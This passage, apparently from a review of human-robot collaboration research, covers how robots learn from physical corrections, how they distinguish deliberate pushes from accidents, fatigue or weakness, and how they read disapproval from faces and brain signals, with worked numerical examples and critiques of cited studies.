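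Few experiments have tested how people trade comfort against speed. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues built a robot that adjusted its speed and range of movement to how close the person was. These adjustments made people feel safer and lowered their mental workload. Of 16 participants, 15 preferred this robot to one that did not adapt, but three of those 15 would probably have chosen the non-adaptive robot if they had a high performance target. What a person wants from a robot can therefore depend on how their employer measures their work.

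Some people accept a delay in return for help. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people to build a coloured tower from memory. A robot's help made the task take longer, yet 67% of participants preferred a robot that brought blocks and pointed out errors without being asked. However, this was a short laboratory task, and working slowly had no consequences for them. In physical assistance, people can also feel that a fully autonomous robot takes away some of their control, according to earlier work reviewed in *Improving through Interaction* (2026).

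A robot could treat posture as one feature among several and learn from corrections how much weight to give it. Suppose the robot can hold a panel at chest height, which scores 0.2 for awkward posture and 0.8 for poor visibility, or at eye height, which scores 0.6 for awkward posture and 0.1 for poor visibility. A worker who gives both features a weight of −1 prefers eye height, which totals −0.7, to chest height, which totals −1.0. A robot with a fixed ergonomic target would keep choosing chest height, and the worker would have to push the panel up each time.

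Learning helps only if the robot has a feature for visibility. With the update rule of Losey and colleagues, a learning rate of one third, and initial weights of −1 for posture and 0 for visibility, a robot with this feature switches to eye height after two pushes. Its posture weight is then −0.73, so it still avoids awkward postures in other tasks. Without the feature, the robot needs eight pushes to switch, and by then its posture weight is positive, so it will seek out awkward postures in other tasks as if the person liked them.

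The methods in this section differ in how much influence they give to the individual.

| Method | Source of the target | How a person can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to risky postures (Kastritsi and colleagues) | Limits adapted from RULA, the same for everyone | They can push through the resistance, but the limits stay the same |
| Ergonomic field (Li and colleagues) | A comfortable region that designers can set for a person or task | Someone has to set a new region |
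| Task allocation with refusals (in Lagomarsino and colleagues' review) | Costs set by designers | By rejecting tasks |
| Contact limits in care (Madan and colleagues) | Survey answers and pain limits | By describing discomfort |

One advantage of a fixed target is that it doesn't rely on people to judge slow damage, which they do poorly. An awkward posture may feel fine for years before it causes an injury, so a robot that learns only from people's current choices could help them hurt themselves. Yazdani and colleagues describe two ways to include comfort in a plan, either as a limit the robot may not cross or as a penalty it weighs against others. Cardona and colleagues want future robots to use both. The limits would suit the individual's body and change as they tire, and people would set preferences such as the pace of the work and how firmly the robot guides them.

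Such a combination could rule out the most dangerous postures and let the worker choose among the rest. Someone still has to set the limit, and RULA and REBA were not designed to set it for an individual with a sore knee. None of the experiments described here gave the same workers both a fixed ergonomic target and one learned from their own corrections, so it is not known which they would prefer or which would leave them less strained after months of work.

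## How can the robot tell disagreement from fatigue, weakness or accident?

Before a robot can learn from a force, its software has to decide whether the person meant it as a correction. Suppose a person has one hand on a robot arm that is raising a panel, and the arm's sensors register a downward force of 15 newtons for one second. The person may want the panel lower. They may have stumbled and caught themselves on the arm, or be tired and leaning on it. Their hand may be too weak to rise as fast as the arm, so it drags on it.

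Bayes' rule combines how likely each cause was beforehand with how likely it is to produce this force. The table shows three situations with made-up numbers. Each arrow runs from a cause's probability before the force to its probability after.

| Cause | Chance of producing this force | Worker at the start of a shift | Same worker at the end of the shift | Patient relearning to lift an arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
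| Disagreement | 30% | 80% → 84% | 30% → 27% | 20% → 17% |
| Stumble | 5% | 10% → 2% | 10% → 1% | 10% → 1% |
| Leaning from tiredness | 40% | 5% → 7% | 50% → 60% | 10% → 12% |
| Hand too weak to follow | 40% | 5% → 7% | 10% → 12% | 60% → 70% |

With the same force, disagreement is 84% likely in the first situation and 17% likely in the last. The force is good evidence against a stumble, which usually gives a shorter knock, but it barely helps distinguish the other three causes because they all produce slow, steady pressure. The robot's conclusion about those three therefore depends almost entirely on the probabilities it started with. More seconds of the same pressure would add little, so the robot needs another kind of evidence, such as muscle activity, or has to ask the person.

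### Accidental and deliberate contact

Accidents are the easiest of these causes to recognise. A collision makes the torque in the joints jump and die away quickly, while a guiding hand builds up force more slowly. Software can filter the torque signal into slow and fast parts and compare them, since a collision has more of its energy in the fast part. The size of the force alone is a less reliable guide, because a firm correction can be stronger than a light knock.

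In *An Online Robot Collision Detection and Identification Scheme*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues recorded seven people as they hit or pushed a moving KUKA arm. Deliberate contacts lasted about 400 milliseconds on average and collisions less than 200. The researchers trained a classifier to label short stretches of the torque signal as collision, deliberate contact or no contact. A second program uses Bayesian decision theory to combine successive labels into a single classification with a confidence estimate. The system identified contacts with an overall accuracy of 99.6% and within 20 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at 40 centimetres per second travels 8 millimetres.

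That accuracy was measured on staged accidents. The participants imitated collisions with fast blows from a soft hammer and made deliberate contacts with gloved hands, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell a hammer from a hand. It could mistake the slow, lasting force of someone who stumbles and grabs the arm for support for a deliberate contact, or a slap meant to stop the arm for a collision. *LiHRA* (2025), a dataset for monitoring risk around robots, also uses staged accidents, in which an actor pretended to be hit. Real accidents are rare and dangerous to provoke, so researchers have few to train classifiers on.

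The rarity of accidents also changes what an accuracy figure means. Zhang and colleagues collected about as many collisions as deliberate contacts, but accidents would be far less common in a job where people guide a robot all day. Suppose one contact in 500 is an accident and the software misclassifies 0.4% of each kind. Out of 10,000 contacts, it would catch nearly all of the 20 accidents, but it would also flag about 40 of the 9,980 deliberate contacts as accidents, so about two out of three alarms would be false.

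Classifiers can also be less accurate for new users. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on one person's contacts with a Jaco2 arm. It distinguished deliberate from accidental contact with about 90% accuracy for that person and about 82% for four new people. The second figure is only modestly better than the roughly 70% it would have scored by labelling every reading from the new people deliberate. The network also mislabelled at least 27% of their accidental readings as deliberate. Some of these errors come from the first moments of a contact, because the researchers scored every reading separately and the network needs several to classify a contact.

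In this system, the robot's response to a deliberate push depends on where the person touches the arm. The system uses a camera to track the person's body and find the point of contact. If the person pushes the gripper, the arm follows their hand. If they push further up the arm, the gripper carries on with its task while the other joints give way. After an accidental contact anywhere, the arm retreats until it is at least about 40 centimetres from the person.

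Some methods have no category for accidents. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) interprets a brief push as one of five commands: follow a different path, keep a wider distance, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.904, compared with 0.583 when the network received only the force and the robot's speed. The improvement came from adding context, such as how close the contact was to the edge of the workspace and whether the push pointed towards a possible target. But if someone leans on the arm for a second, the software will still choose whichever command fits best. The pushes in the study's data lasted between 0.53 and 1.98 seconds, and a tired person's lean could easily fall in that range.

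### What each mistake costs

If the robot mistakes an accident for a correction, its arm yields when it should retreat, and a robot that learns from pushes also changes its objective for the rest of the task. If it mistakes a correction for an accident, it backs away from someone who is trying to guide it, and the correction is lost. These mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose the first is $c$ times as costly as the second. The robot should then retreat whenever the probability of an accident is above

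$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c = 9$, it should retreat at anything above 10%, even though most of the contacts near that threshold will be deliberate.

Many industrial robots don't try to tell the difference and stop at every touch. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) measured how much time this wastes. They covered a UR10e arm with pressure-sensitive skin and made it hit three hanging buckets of stones, which represented human arms, and a force gauge, which represented a trapped hand. At 60 centimetres per second, the task took 14.5 seconds when the robot stopped at every touch and 8 seconds when it stopped only when the estimated force exceeded a safe limit. At 40 centimetres per second, the times were 21 and 6.3 seconds. The buckets sometimes swung back and hit the arm again, which probably made stopping at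 every touch look slower than it would be with people.

The limits come from the safety standard ISO 10218-2:2025, which allows 140 newtons on the back of a trapped hand and 280 newtons in a brief impact. The robot estimates the force from its speed and the effective mass of the part that made contact. These estimates were higher than the average measured forces, as they should be for safety. In 60 clamping tests, though, the force averaged about 117 newtons after the researchers allowed for a foam pad on the gauge, with a standard deviation of 53, so some impacts probably exceeded the 140-newton limit.

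This method works without guessing the person's intention, so it is well suited to preventing injury. It doesn't help the robot learn, because the arm carries on through every light touch, including gentle corrections.

### Why a tired person may seem to care less

Fatigue is harder to detect than an accident because a tired person's correction is still deliberate. Models of how people correct robots, such as the one in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), usually give effort a fixed penalty $\lambda$. In a simple version, a person who gains a benefit $b$ from each newton of push chooses the force $u$ that maximises

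$$b\,u - \lambda u^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad u = \frac{b}{2\lambda}$$

If $b$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the person pushes with 20 newtons. Suppose they get tired and mind effort twice as much, so their true $\lambda$ is 0.2. They now push with 10 newtons. A robot that still uses 0.1 will calculate that $b$ is 2, as if the person cared half as much as before.

Losey and colleagues' update rule has the same bias, because a weaker push changes the weights less. In the earlier cup example, half the force would give a height weight of −0.06 instead of −0.12, and a dip of 13.5 centimetres instead of 27. The person would have to push again to get the same result, which tires them further. If they decide another push isn't worth the effort, a robot that treats the lack of a push as approval will make the error larger.

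A robot that allows for changing preferences can make this worse. The Kalman filter described earlier lets the person's weights drift a little between corrections. If someone's pushes get weaker over a shift, the filter can only account for the trend as a gradual change in preferences, because it has no variable for the person's strength.

These biases follow from the equations, but none of the experiments on learning from pushes described here compared the weights a robot learned from the same people when rested and when tired. In Losey and colleagues' first user study, each person's recorded runs added up to about three minutes, which is too short for much fatigue. There is also some evidence that force may not fade as the example assumes. In Kiki and colleagues' experiment, people's force hardly changed before they gave up, but they had to complete a set movement. People who choose when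 to correct a robot might push more gently, push less often, or wait until it makes a bigger mistake.

Using muscle activity instead of force can create the opposite bias. Suppose a person's muscle is 20% active when they push with 10 newtons while rested, and 30% active for the same push when they are tired. A robot calibrated on the rested muscle would estimate 15 newtons and infer that the person cares more than before.

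Recalibration can correct a steady shift like this, but not the weaker correlation between EMG and force that *Influence of Muscle Fatigue on Electromyogram-Kinematic Correlation During Robot-Assisted Upper Limb Training* reports in tired muscles. The study included ten healthy people. The robot's help left some of them less tired than others, so the researchers added a fully tiring exercise without the robot to check the result. EMG becomes a poorer guide to force as fatigue sets in, which is when a robot would most need it to interpret a weak push.

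### Estimating intention and capability together

Force and EMG are more informative together. If EMG rises while force stays the same, the muscle may be tired. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use both signals in a wearable robot that helps people move an arm, described in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability*. When the person's elbow leaves the planned path, they may be aiming somewhere else or unable to follow. If the robot mistakes a new goal for weakness, it will give unneeded help. In the opposite case, it will move the target to wherever the arm has sagged and withhold help.

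The robot keeps a separate estimate for each explanation. The *intended trajectory* is the usual path bent towards where the person seems to be going. *Capability* is the largest torque the person can effectively produce at the elbow. The software calculates the torque they are producing from the motion of the arm and the forces between the arm and the robot, and compares it with

$$\text{muscle activity} \times \text{estimated capability}$$

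Suppose the capability estimate is 40 newton-metres. The person should produce 12 newton-metres at 30% muscle activity. If they now need 40% activity to produce 12, when the estimate predicts 16 at that level, the gap suggests that their capability has fallen towards 30.

Evidence for a new goal comes from torque with which the person keeps working against the robot's help. The software adds this up over time and lets the total fade, so a brief knock has little effect. A number between 0 and 1 called the *attribution gate*, $\alpha$, then divides the credit between the two explanations. It moves gradually towards

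$$\frac{E_{\text{traj}} + 0.5\,E_0}{E_{\text{traj}} + E_{\text{cap}} + E_0}$$

where $E_{\text{traj}}$ is the evidence for a new goal, $E_{\text{cap}}$ is the evidence for a change in capability, and $E_0$ is a small constant that stops weak evidence from having a large effect. With $E_0$ at 0.1, evidence of 0.6 for a new goal and 0.1 for a change in capability gives 0.81. Swapping the two gives 0.19. If there is almost no evidence for either, the gate moves towards 0.5.

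The software repeats these steps 50 times a second. It updates the gate, then re-estimates capability from recent measurements, weighting each one by the value of $1-\alpha$ when it was recorded. Next it adjusts the intended trajectory, multiplying the evidence for a new goal by the current $\alpha$, and calculates how much help the arm needs. A higher $\alpha$ makes the path change more and the capability estimate change less.

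The robot starts helping when a movement needs more than half of the person's estimated capability. For a movement that takes 18 newton-metres, someone with an estimated capability of 40 newton-metres has a threshold of 20 and gets no help. If the estimate falls to 30, the threshold drops to 15 and the robot supplies about 3 newton-metres.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine healthy people with an average age of 24. Participants reached for targets at three heights with no load, a light load or a heavy load on the wrist. The robot was not given information about the target or the load. If the gate works, $\alpha$ should rise when the target differs from the usual middle one and fall when the arm carries a load.

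| Average value of α | No load | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low target | 0.573 | 0.549 | 0.435 |
| Middle target | 0.489 | 0.377 | 0.402 |
| High target | 0.617 | 0.745 | 0.606 |

The gate mostly moved in the expected direction. But with the low target and the heavy load, it assigned more weight to capability even though the person had deliberately changed goal. At the middle target, the heavy load moved the gate no further than the light load did. On average the gate stayed well away from 0 and 1, so it divided the evidence between the explanations.

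The average tracking error was 0.017 radians (about 1 degree) with the gate, 0.041 when the robot estimated both quantities without a gate, and 0.127 when it followed a fixed path and helped in proportion to the error. The fixed method was bound to do badly because its path always led to the middle target and the researchers measured the error from that path. It is fairer to compare the methods with and without the gate, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method without the gate also bent its path correctly towards low, middle and high targets. Most of the demonstrated benefit therefore comes from estimating both quantities, and the gate's contribution is still uncertain.

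In a second experiment, the same nine people moved a cup to three heights before and after tiring their arms by lifting weights. Estimated capability fell from about 46 to 37 newton-metres on average, and the robot's help rose by 0.25 to 0.30 newton-metres, depending on the height. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.331 and p = 0.488). The mean and median frequencies of the EMG also fell, as they usually do in tired muscles, but not significantly. The rise in tracking error was the only significant change (p < 0.001). The averages all moved as the method predicts, but nine people are too few to rule out chance, and the researchers did not check the capability estimate against a direct strength test afterwards.

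The word "capability" also covers more than strength. In the first experiment, the capability estimate fell although nobody's arm got weaker, because the muscles had to work harder to lift a load the software didn't account for. Extra help is a sensible response whether the arm is weak or the cup is heavy. But a therapist who used the estimate to track a patient's recovery could be badly misled.

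### People whose movements do not fit the model

Li and colleagues designed their robot for rehabilitation but used weights and tiredness to imitate impairment. Similarly, *Adaptive Robot Mediated Upper Limb Training Using Electromyogram Based Muscle Fatigue Indicators* tested a fatigue-adaptive rowing exercise on 30 healthy people, although the exercise was meant for stroke patients, who may tire quickly. It is unknown how well these methods interpret signals from the people they are meant for, although their formulas suggest some likely errors.

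Tremor could make a deliberate push look like an accident or like noise. A hand that shakes five times a second presses in each direction for about a tenth of a second, which is closer to the duration of the collisions in Zhang and colleagues' study than to that of the deliberate contacts. Tremor could also mislead Bobu and colleagues' method for detecting missing features, which lowers its confidence estimate, $\beta$, when part of a push has no effect on any known feature. If someone presses down with 5 newtons while their hand shakes sideways with 5 newtons, the estimate of $\beta$ is one twenty-fifth of what it would be with 1 newton of sideways force. The robot would then learn little from the correction, even though it already had the right feature to interpret it.

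Limited strength has a more predictable effect. Song and colleagues use the size of the force to help predict how far the person wants to shift the path. Their software registers a contact only when the estimated torque stays above a threshold, so a weak push could produce too small a shift, or none. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't adapt to individual users.

Pain may be the hardest case, because a strong person in pain may avoid using their strength. They may stop pushing early, or tense opposing muscles to protect the joint. Li and colleagues' software would then detect high muscle activity with little torque and lower its estimate of the person's capability. The robot might then help more and push a sore elbow further along a path the person was trying to avoid.

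One remedy is to learn how each person's actions differ from what they intend. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, did this for a sip-and-puff device, with which people control a machine by breathing into a straw. Each participant first practised the commands, so the researchers could measure how often an intended soft puff came out as a hard one, and so on. The software then estimates the action $a$ that the person wanted from the measured breath $\phi_m$:

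$$P(a \mid \phi_m) \propto P(a) \sum_{\phi_i} P(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\, P(\phi_i \mid a)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the breath they intended. The term $P(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)$ describes the person's physical errors, and $P(\phi_i \mid a)$ allows for the chance that they misremember which breath does what.

Suppose a soft puff moves the robot, a hard puff changes its mode, and the person remembers this perfectly. At this point in the task, moving is the sensible choice 80% of the time, but the device registers a hard puff. If the person's soft puffs come out hard 5% of the time and their hard puffs come out correctly 95% of the time, there is a 17% chance that they meant to move. For another person, whose figures are 40% and 90%, the chance is 64%. The robot should therefore respond differently to the same puff from these two people.

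Ten people used the system to steer a simulated robot in 360 trials. When the software replaced probable mistakes with its best guess at the command the person intended, they finished faster, succeeded more often and reported less workload. When it only blocked probable mistakes, they took longer than with no help, because they had to work out what to do instead. The software changed a command only when its confidence was fairly high, and otherwise left the person in control.

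The method needs a good estimate of what the person ought to do next, and in this experiment the route was fixed. If someone wanted to take an unusual route, the low value of $P(a)$ could lead the software to treat their choice as a slip and "correct" it. This risk is greatest for people with severe impairments, because their record of frequent errors makes the software more likely to classify a deliberate choice as another error. They also have fewer ways to object. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) points out that the simple devices available to them produce sparse signals, with less information about what they want. A robot could ask a question they can answer with a single breath, or offer an undo command that its software never reinterprets.

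## Can a robot read disapproval from faces, gaze and brain signals?

A frown takes no strength and no special device, so it could reveal an objection from someone who can't push the robot's arm or has no hand free. People also react to robots without being asked, so their reactions provide data with little extra effort. But a robot that sees a frown still has to work out whether the person was reacting to it, which of its actions prompted the reaction, and whether the person thought that action was good or bad.

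### From a face to a judgement

Most systems first turn video into numbers. A widely used program called OpenFace finds the face in each frame and estimates which way the head is turned and how active each *facial action unit* is. An action unit is one small movement, such as lowering the eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the mouth. The system then has to match these movements to events. Some reactions come a second or two after an event, and others come before it because people can see a collision coming. The system also needs examples of reactions to events whose value to the viewer is already known.

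Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, obtained such examples by paying people according to a computer program's success. Seventeen people, most of them computer science students, watched the program drive a bus around a grid on a screen. It earned them $6 for each passenger it picked up, and cost them $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The program switched at random between three goals, one of which was to hit parked cars, which gave participants plenty to react to. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

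Six of the researchers first tried the same task as the software. They watched the participants' faces beside a version of the game that hid what each object was, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. Judging by their average scores, they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them got about 78% right and was the only one who clearly beat chance.

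The software used OpenFace's action units and head positions. It recognised nods and shakes by subtracting the person's average head position and measuring how quickly the head moved back and forth. Frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after an event. The best time window the researchers tried started at the event, so the software always had to wait before it could judge.

A neural network turned each window into probabilities for the three outcomes. It received no information about the game, so that it might also work in other tasks. Since one reaction is weak evidence, the software combined many of them to find the most probable ranking $m$ of the objects:

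$$P(m \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \propto P(m)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(r_m(o_i) \mid x_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the reaction to event $i$, $o_i$ is the object involved, and $r_m(o_i)$ is the value of that object under the ranking. Suppose that each time the bus hits a parked car, the network gives a 40% chance that the event cost $5, 35% that it cost $1, and 25% that it earned $6. If all rankings start out equally likely, the probability that parked cars are the best object falls from 25% after one crash to 6% after five, while the probability that they are the worst rises from 40% to 62%. This calculation treats the five reactions as independent, although someone in a bad mood may frown at everything.

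### How well EMPATHIC worked

Cui and colleagues held out one round per participant from the training data and tested the network on those rounds. Its rankings were better than chance (p = 0.0024), but the training data included the same people's faces from other rounds. In a preliminary test with ten new people, the bus changed its behaviour during the game in response to their reactions. It earned more than a randomly behaving bus for nine of them. For seven, the ranking with the highest estimated probability at the end would have led to the best behaviour.

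The researchers then tested the network on fourteen of the original participants as they watched a real robot arm sort objects. The viewers earned $2 for each can the arm put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The network, trained only on the bus game, rated each moment as good or bad, and the researchers averaged these ratings over all viewers for each of eight arm motions. Ranking the motions by average rating matched their true order fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (p = 0.034).

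This is evidence that the link between reaction and outcome can carry over from one task to another. But the same people took part in both tasks, each time with their own money at stake and nothing to do except watch. The correlation also depends on averaging across viewers, whereas a robot at work may have only one person to watch.

### Results on unfamiliar faces

Later researchers have tested their software on people it was not trained on. For *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) recorded people watching videos of robots and humans failing, mixed with videos in which nothing went wrong. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below, while an ordinary camera filmed them from the front. The software was used to detect whether the person was reacting to a failure.

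*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's most recent contest, which used webcam recordings that people made at home. In one task, the software had to distinguish reactions to failures from reactions to uneventful videos. In the other, the videos stopped before the outcome, and the software had to predict whether the viewer expected things to go well or badly. The table gives the results of the organisers' baseline models and of the neckband study.

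| What people watched | Input to the software | Correct on new people | Simplest possible guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, in a laboratory | Neckband | 65.8% | 58% |
| Failures, in a laboratory | OpenFace features | 60.6% | 58% |
| Failures, in a laboratory | Raw video | 51.5% | 58% |
| Failures, at home | Raw video | 50.4% (balanced) | 50% |
| Videos stopped before the outcome | Raw video | 57.2% (balanced) | 50% |

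The simplest guess is always the more common answer. The last two rows use balanced accuracy, which gives each answer equal weight. This matters in the fourth row, because 87% of those clips showed failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would be right 87% of the time. Three teams entered valid models in the contest and beat the baseline in at least one task, but the organisers do not report by how much.

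Accuracy in the neckband study rose to 84.7% when the researchers trained a model on 5% of the same person's data, about 15 seconds of video. This suggests that people differ in how they react, but the figure is probably too high because the researchers picked the 5% at random, so the training and test data could include neighbouring moments from the same video. The neckband needs about five minutes of setup, in which the wearer copies facial movements, and it is very sensitive to changes in lighting.

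In all these recordings, people watched robots or other people on a screen instead of working with a robot themselves. Some newer datasets are closer to real work. *RFM-HRI* (2026), for example, covers how experts and non-experts reacted to staged failures of a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency medical supplies.

### Why most alarms would be false

A working robot makes far fewer errors than the robots in these recordings, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as in detecting accidental contact. Suppose the robot makes an error in one action out of 100, and the software correctly identifies 85% of errors and 85% of normal actions. In 1,000 actions, it would catch 8 or 9 of the 10 errors but also raise about 149 false alarms, so 95% of its alarms would be false. The table gives the share of false alarms for other error rates and levels of accuracy.

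| Accuracy | Half of actions are errors | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66%, as for new people with the neckband | 34% | 82% | 98% |
| 85%, as after training on the same person | 15% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

If one action in 100 is an error and the software catches 85% of errors, it can raise a false alarm on no more than about one normal action in 115 for at least half of its alarms to be real.

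An earlier edition of the contest shows the same effect in real conversations. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) provided nearly 16 hours of data on the faces, heads and voices of 42 people as they talked with a social robot or a voice assistant. In one task, the software had to detect when the person tried to correct the robot, which occurred in 3.3% of the three-second windows. The baseline model classified about 97% of the windows correctly, but a program that never detected a correction would do about as well.

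When the organisers simulated live use, that model detected 29% of these moments and raised 97 false alarms. Its overall F1 score, listed as 0.13, implies that it detected 9 of 31, so about 92% of its alarms were false. (The paper's text gives the score as 0.29, which does not fit the other figures.) A second task was to detect errors as defined by the robot's design. The figures imply that the model detected about 34 of 86 errors and raised 163 false alarms, or nearly one a minute if the test conversations were of average length. Two teams beat these baselines.

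A detector that is too unreliable to trigger alarms may still help a robot learn a lasting preference, because the robot can compare many reactions. Suppose someone dislikes cups carried high, and the software flags 66% of their reactions to high cups as disapproval and 34% of their reactions to low ones. After 20 cups of each kind, it would flag about 13 high cups and 7 low ones. Any single flag could easily be wrong, but the difference between the two counts is probably not due to chance. This works only if the robot does the action often and the person keeps reacting to it.

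### Asking before acting

If most alarms are false, the robot can respond to each one by asking a question. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a robot arm that does this. Its software flags a possible error when more than half of the last four seconds of facial movement looks like a reaction to one, or when the person says something that suggests surprise. The arm responds to the flag only if it is moving or has moved within the past three seconds. It then pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says nothing is wrong, the software becomes less sensitive for a while.

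Twenty-eight people built a bench with the robot arm and then told it how to pack objects into boxes. The robot accepted spoken complaints from everyone, but watched for reactions from only half of them.

| | Reactions and complaints | Complaints only |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in assembly | 9.0 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Average delay in packing | 4.8 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Errors detected in assembly | 100% | 100% |
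| Errors detected in packing | 100% | 91.7% |

Both differences in delay were statistically significant. The 100% figure includes errors that people reported themselves. Unprompted reactions accounted for 38.5% of detections in assembly and 53.8% in packing, and some of those reactions were spoken. Facial movements alone led to about 23% of detections in assembly and 46% in packing.

Some of the time saved came from people complaining sooner when the robot also asked questions. In the packing task, the robot detected errors no faster from reactions than from complaints. Participants were more satisfied with how the questioning robot handled errors, and they tended to see even unnecessary questions as a sign of awareness. The researchers do not report how many questions were unnecessary. But each session was short and had planned errors, so people might be less patient with a robot that asked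 150 needless questions in 1,000 actions.

### Reactions that change over time

Most of this software examines a few seconds at a time, but people's reactions also depend on what has happened before. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two datasets that cover whole interactions. In the first, 72 people played a video game with a small humanoid robot, which sometimes crossed to their side of the screen to help. Their faces were more active during these visits in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The robot also behaved differently in the later games, which could explain some of the drop. However, people's reactions had already weakened between the first visit of the third game and the last visit of the fourth.

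In the second dataset, a robot photographed 40 people. They became slightly less expressive over the robot's 24 actions, but more expressive during the four actions before each photo. A robot that expects reactions to stay equally strong could therefore mistake boredom for approval. Candon and colleagues recommend that future models consider the history of an interaction, but did not test whether this makes predictions more accurate.

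In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and found another reason for robots to remember past interactions. Three of the seven people who came back reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong, so leaning in and gesturing can be a reaction to the absence of an error. Reactions to errors began 18.8 seconds after the error on average, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so a window of a few seconds would often miss them or link them to the wrong action.

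### Error signals from the brain

When a robot does something unexpected, the brain of a person watching produces a brief electrical response, which EEG electrodes can pick up at the front and top of the head. Researchers call the mismatch between what the person expected and what the robot did *cognitive conflict*. The response could reveal surprise in someone whose face stays still, but it is small compared with the rest of the brain's activity. In the laboratory, researchers usually find it by averaging many recordings lined up with the moment of the error. Averaging 100 recordings reduces random noise by a factor of ten. A robot responding to a single error has only one recording, so it needs a classifier that can find the response in the noise.

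Singh, Liu and Lin (2023), in *Neuroadaptation in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, used brain signals to adjust a robot arm's resistance to each person moving it. The robot resisted as participants guided the arm towards a position with its elbow stretched out, where it can no longer move in some directions. A neural network classified 1.2-second stretches of EEG as no conflict, slow conflict or sudden conflict, which gave the robot a reward of 100, 50 or −100 respectively. A learning algorithm adjusted the resistance to increase the reward.

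Singh and colleagues conclude that the adaptation reduced conflict, but their evidence is weak. Between the first and last thirds of the session, the power of two kinds of slow brain wave fell with the adaptive robot (p = 0.030 and p = 0.029). With the ordinary robot, the corresponding p-values were 0.065 and 0.066. These results fall just on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers do not report a test comparing the two robots. People also pushed less hard as the session went on, and movement can add slow waves to an EEG recording.

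The article leaves the network's results to a supplement, so it is not clear how often the network classified a single stretch correctly. The network had learned from an earlier experiment, and nobody could independently check what each participant felt at a given moment. Accuracy matters as much here as it does for faces. A system that classified every 1.2 seconds of a 15-minute session would make 750 classifications. If the robot did nothing surprising in that time, a false-alarm rate of 5% would still produce nearly 40 false alarms.

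The researchers also consider the setup suitable only for a laboratory. Participants wore a wired cap with 32 electrodes, which takes a long time to fit, and its conductive gel can dry out. The researchers discarded the EEG data of two of the 14 participants because it was corrupted, and they estimate that processing added a delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds. They propose wireless caps with dry electrodes but have not tested them with this robot. Participants also found the adaptive robot frustrating, which the researchers attribute to its constant changes.

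### Do facial movements reveal emotions?

Some systems for reading faces first label an emotion and then decide how the robot should respond. Many psychologists object to the first step. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) explains that early researchers mostly treated expressions as signs of emotion, while more recent ones point out that faces also move when people sneeze, yawn or adjust to bright light. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. An annoyed person may also keep a straight face.

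Candon and colleagues, citing a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, warn that similar expressions can mean different things in different cultures and contexts. If so, a robot that learned to read anger in one group could misread people in another, and more examples from the first group would not help.

A robot may not need to know what emotion a person feels. Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to look for correlations between reactions and errors instead of interpreting the reactions themselves. EMPATHIC's network works this way, mapping facial movements directly to the value of an event. If someone always laughs when the robot drops a cup, laughter is good evidence of a dropped cup, whatever the person feels. Whether a system infers emotions or skips that step may also matter under the European Union's ban on inferring emotions at work.

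This reply requires the robot to read much less from the face, but people must still react differently when the robot makes an error, and do so consistently enough for it to learn the difference.

### Smiles at mistakes and faces that show nothing

Cui and colleagues found that smiles, though common in their experiment, were not strongly linked to either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated smiles as positive feedback. Cui and colleagues' network still did better than chance because it used other movements and did not assume that smiling meant approval.

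*Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016) counted people's reactions as they taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. The robot repeated the moves for one limb at a time and sometimes deliberately got them wrong. The first two columns of figures show how often, on average, people made each movement while the robot demonstrated the moves for one limb. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows what share of each movement would occur during mistakes if the robot got one limb in ten wrong.

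| Movement | Robot correct | Robot wrong | Share during mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 | 33% |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 | 22% |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 | 19% |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 | 16% |

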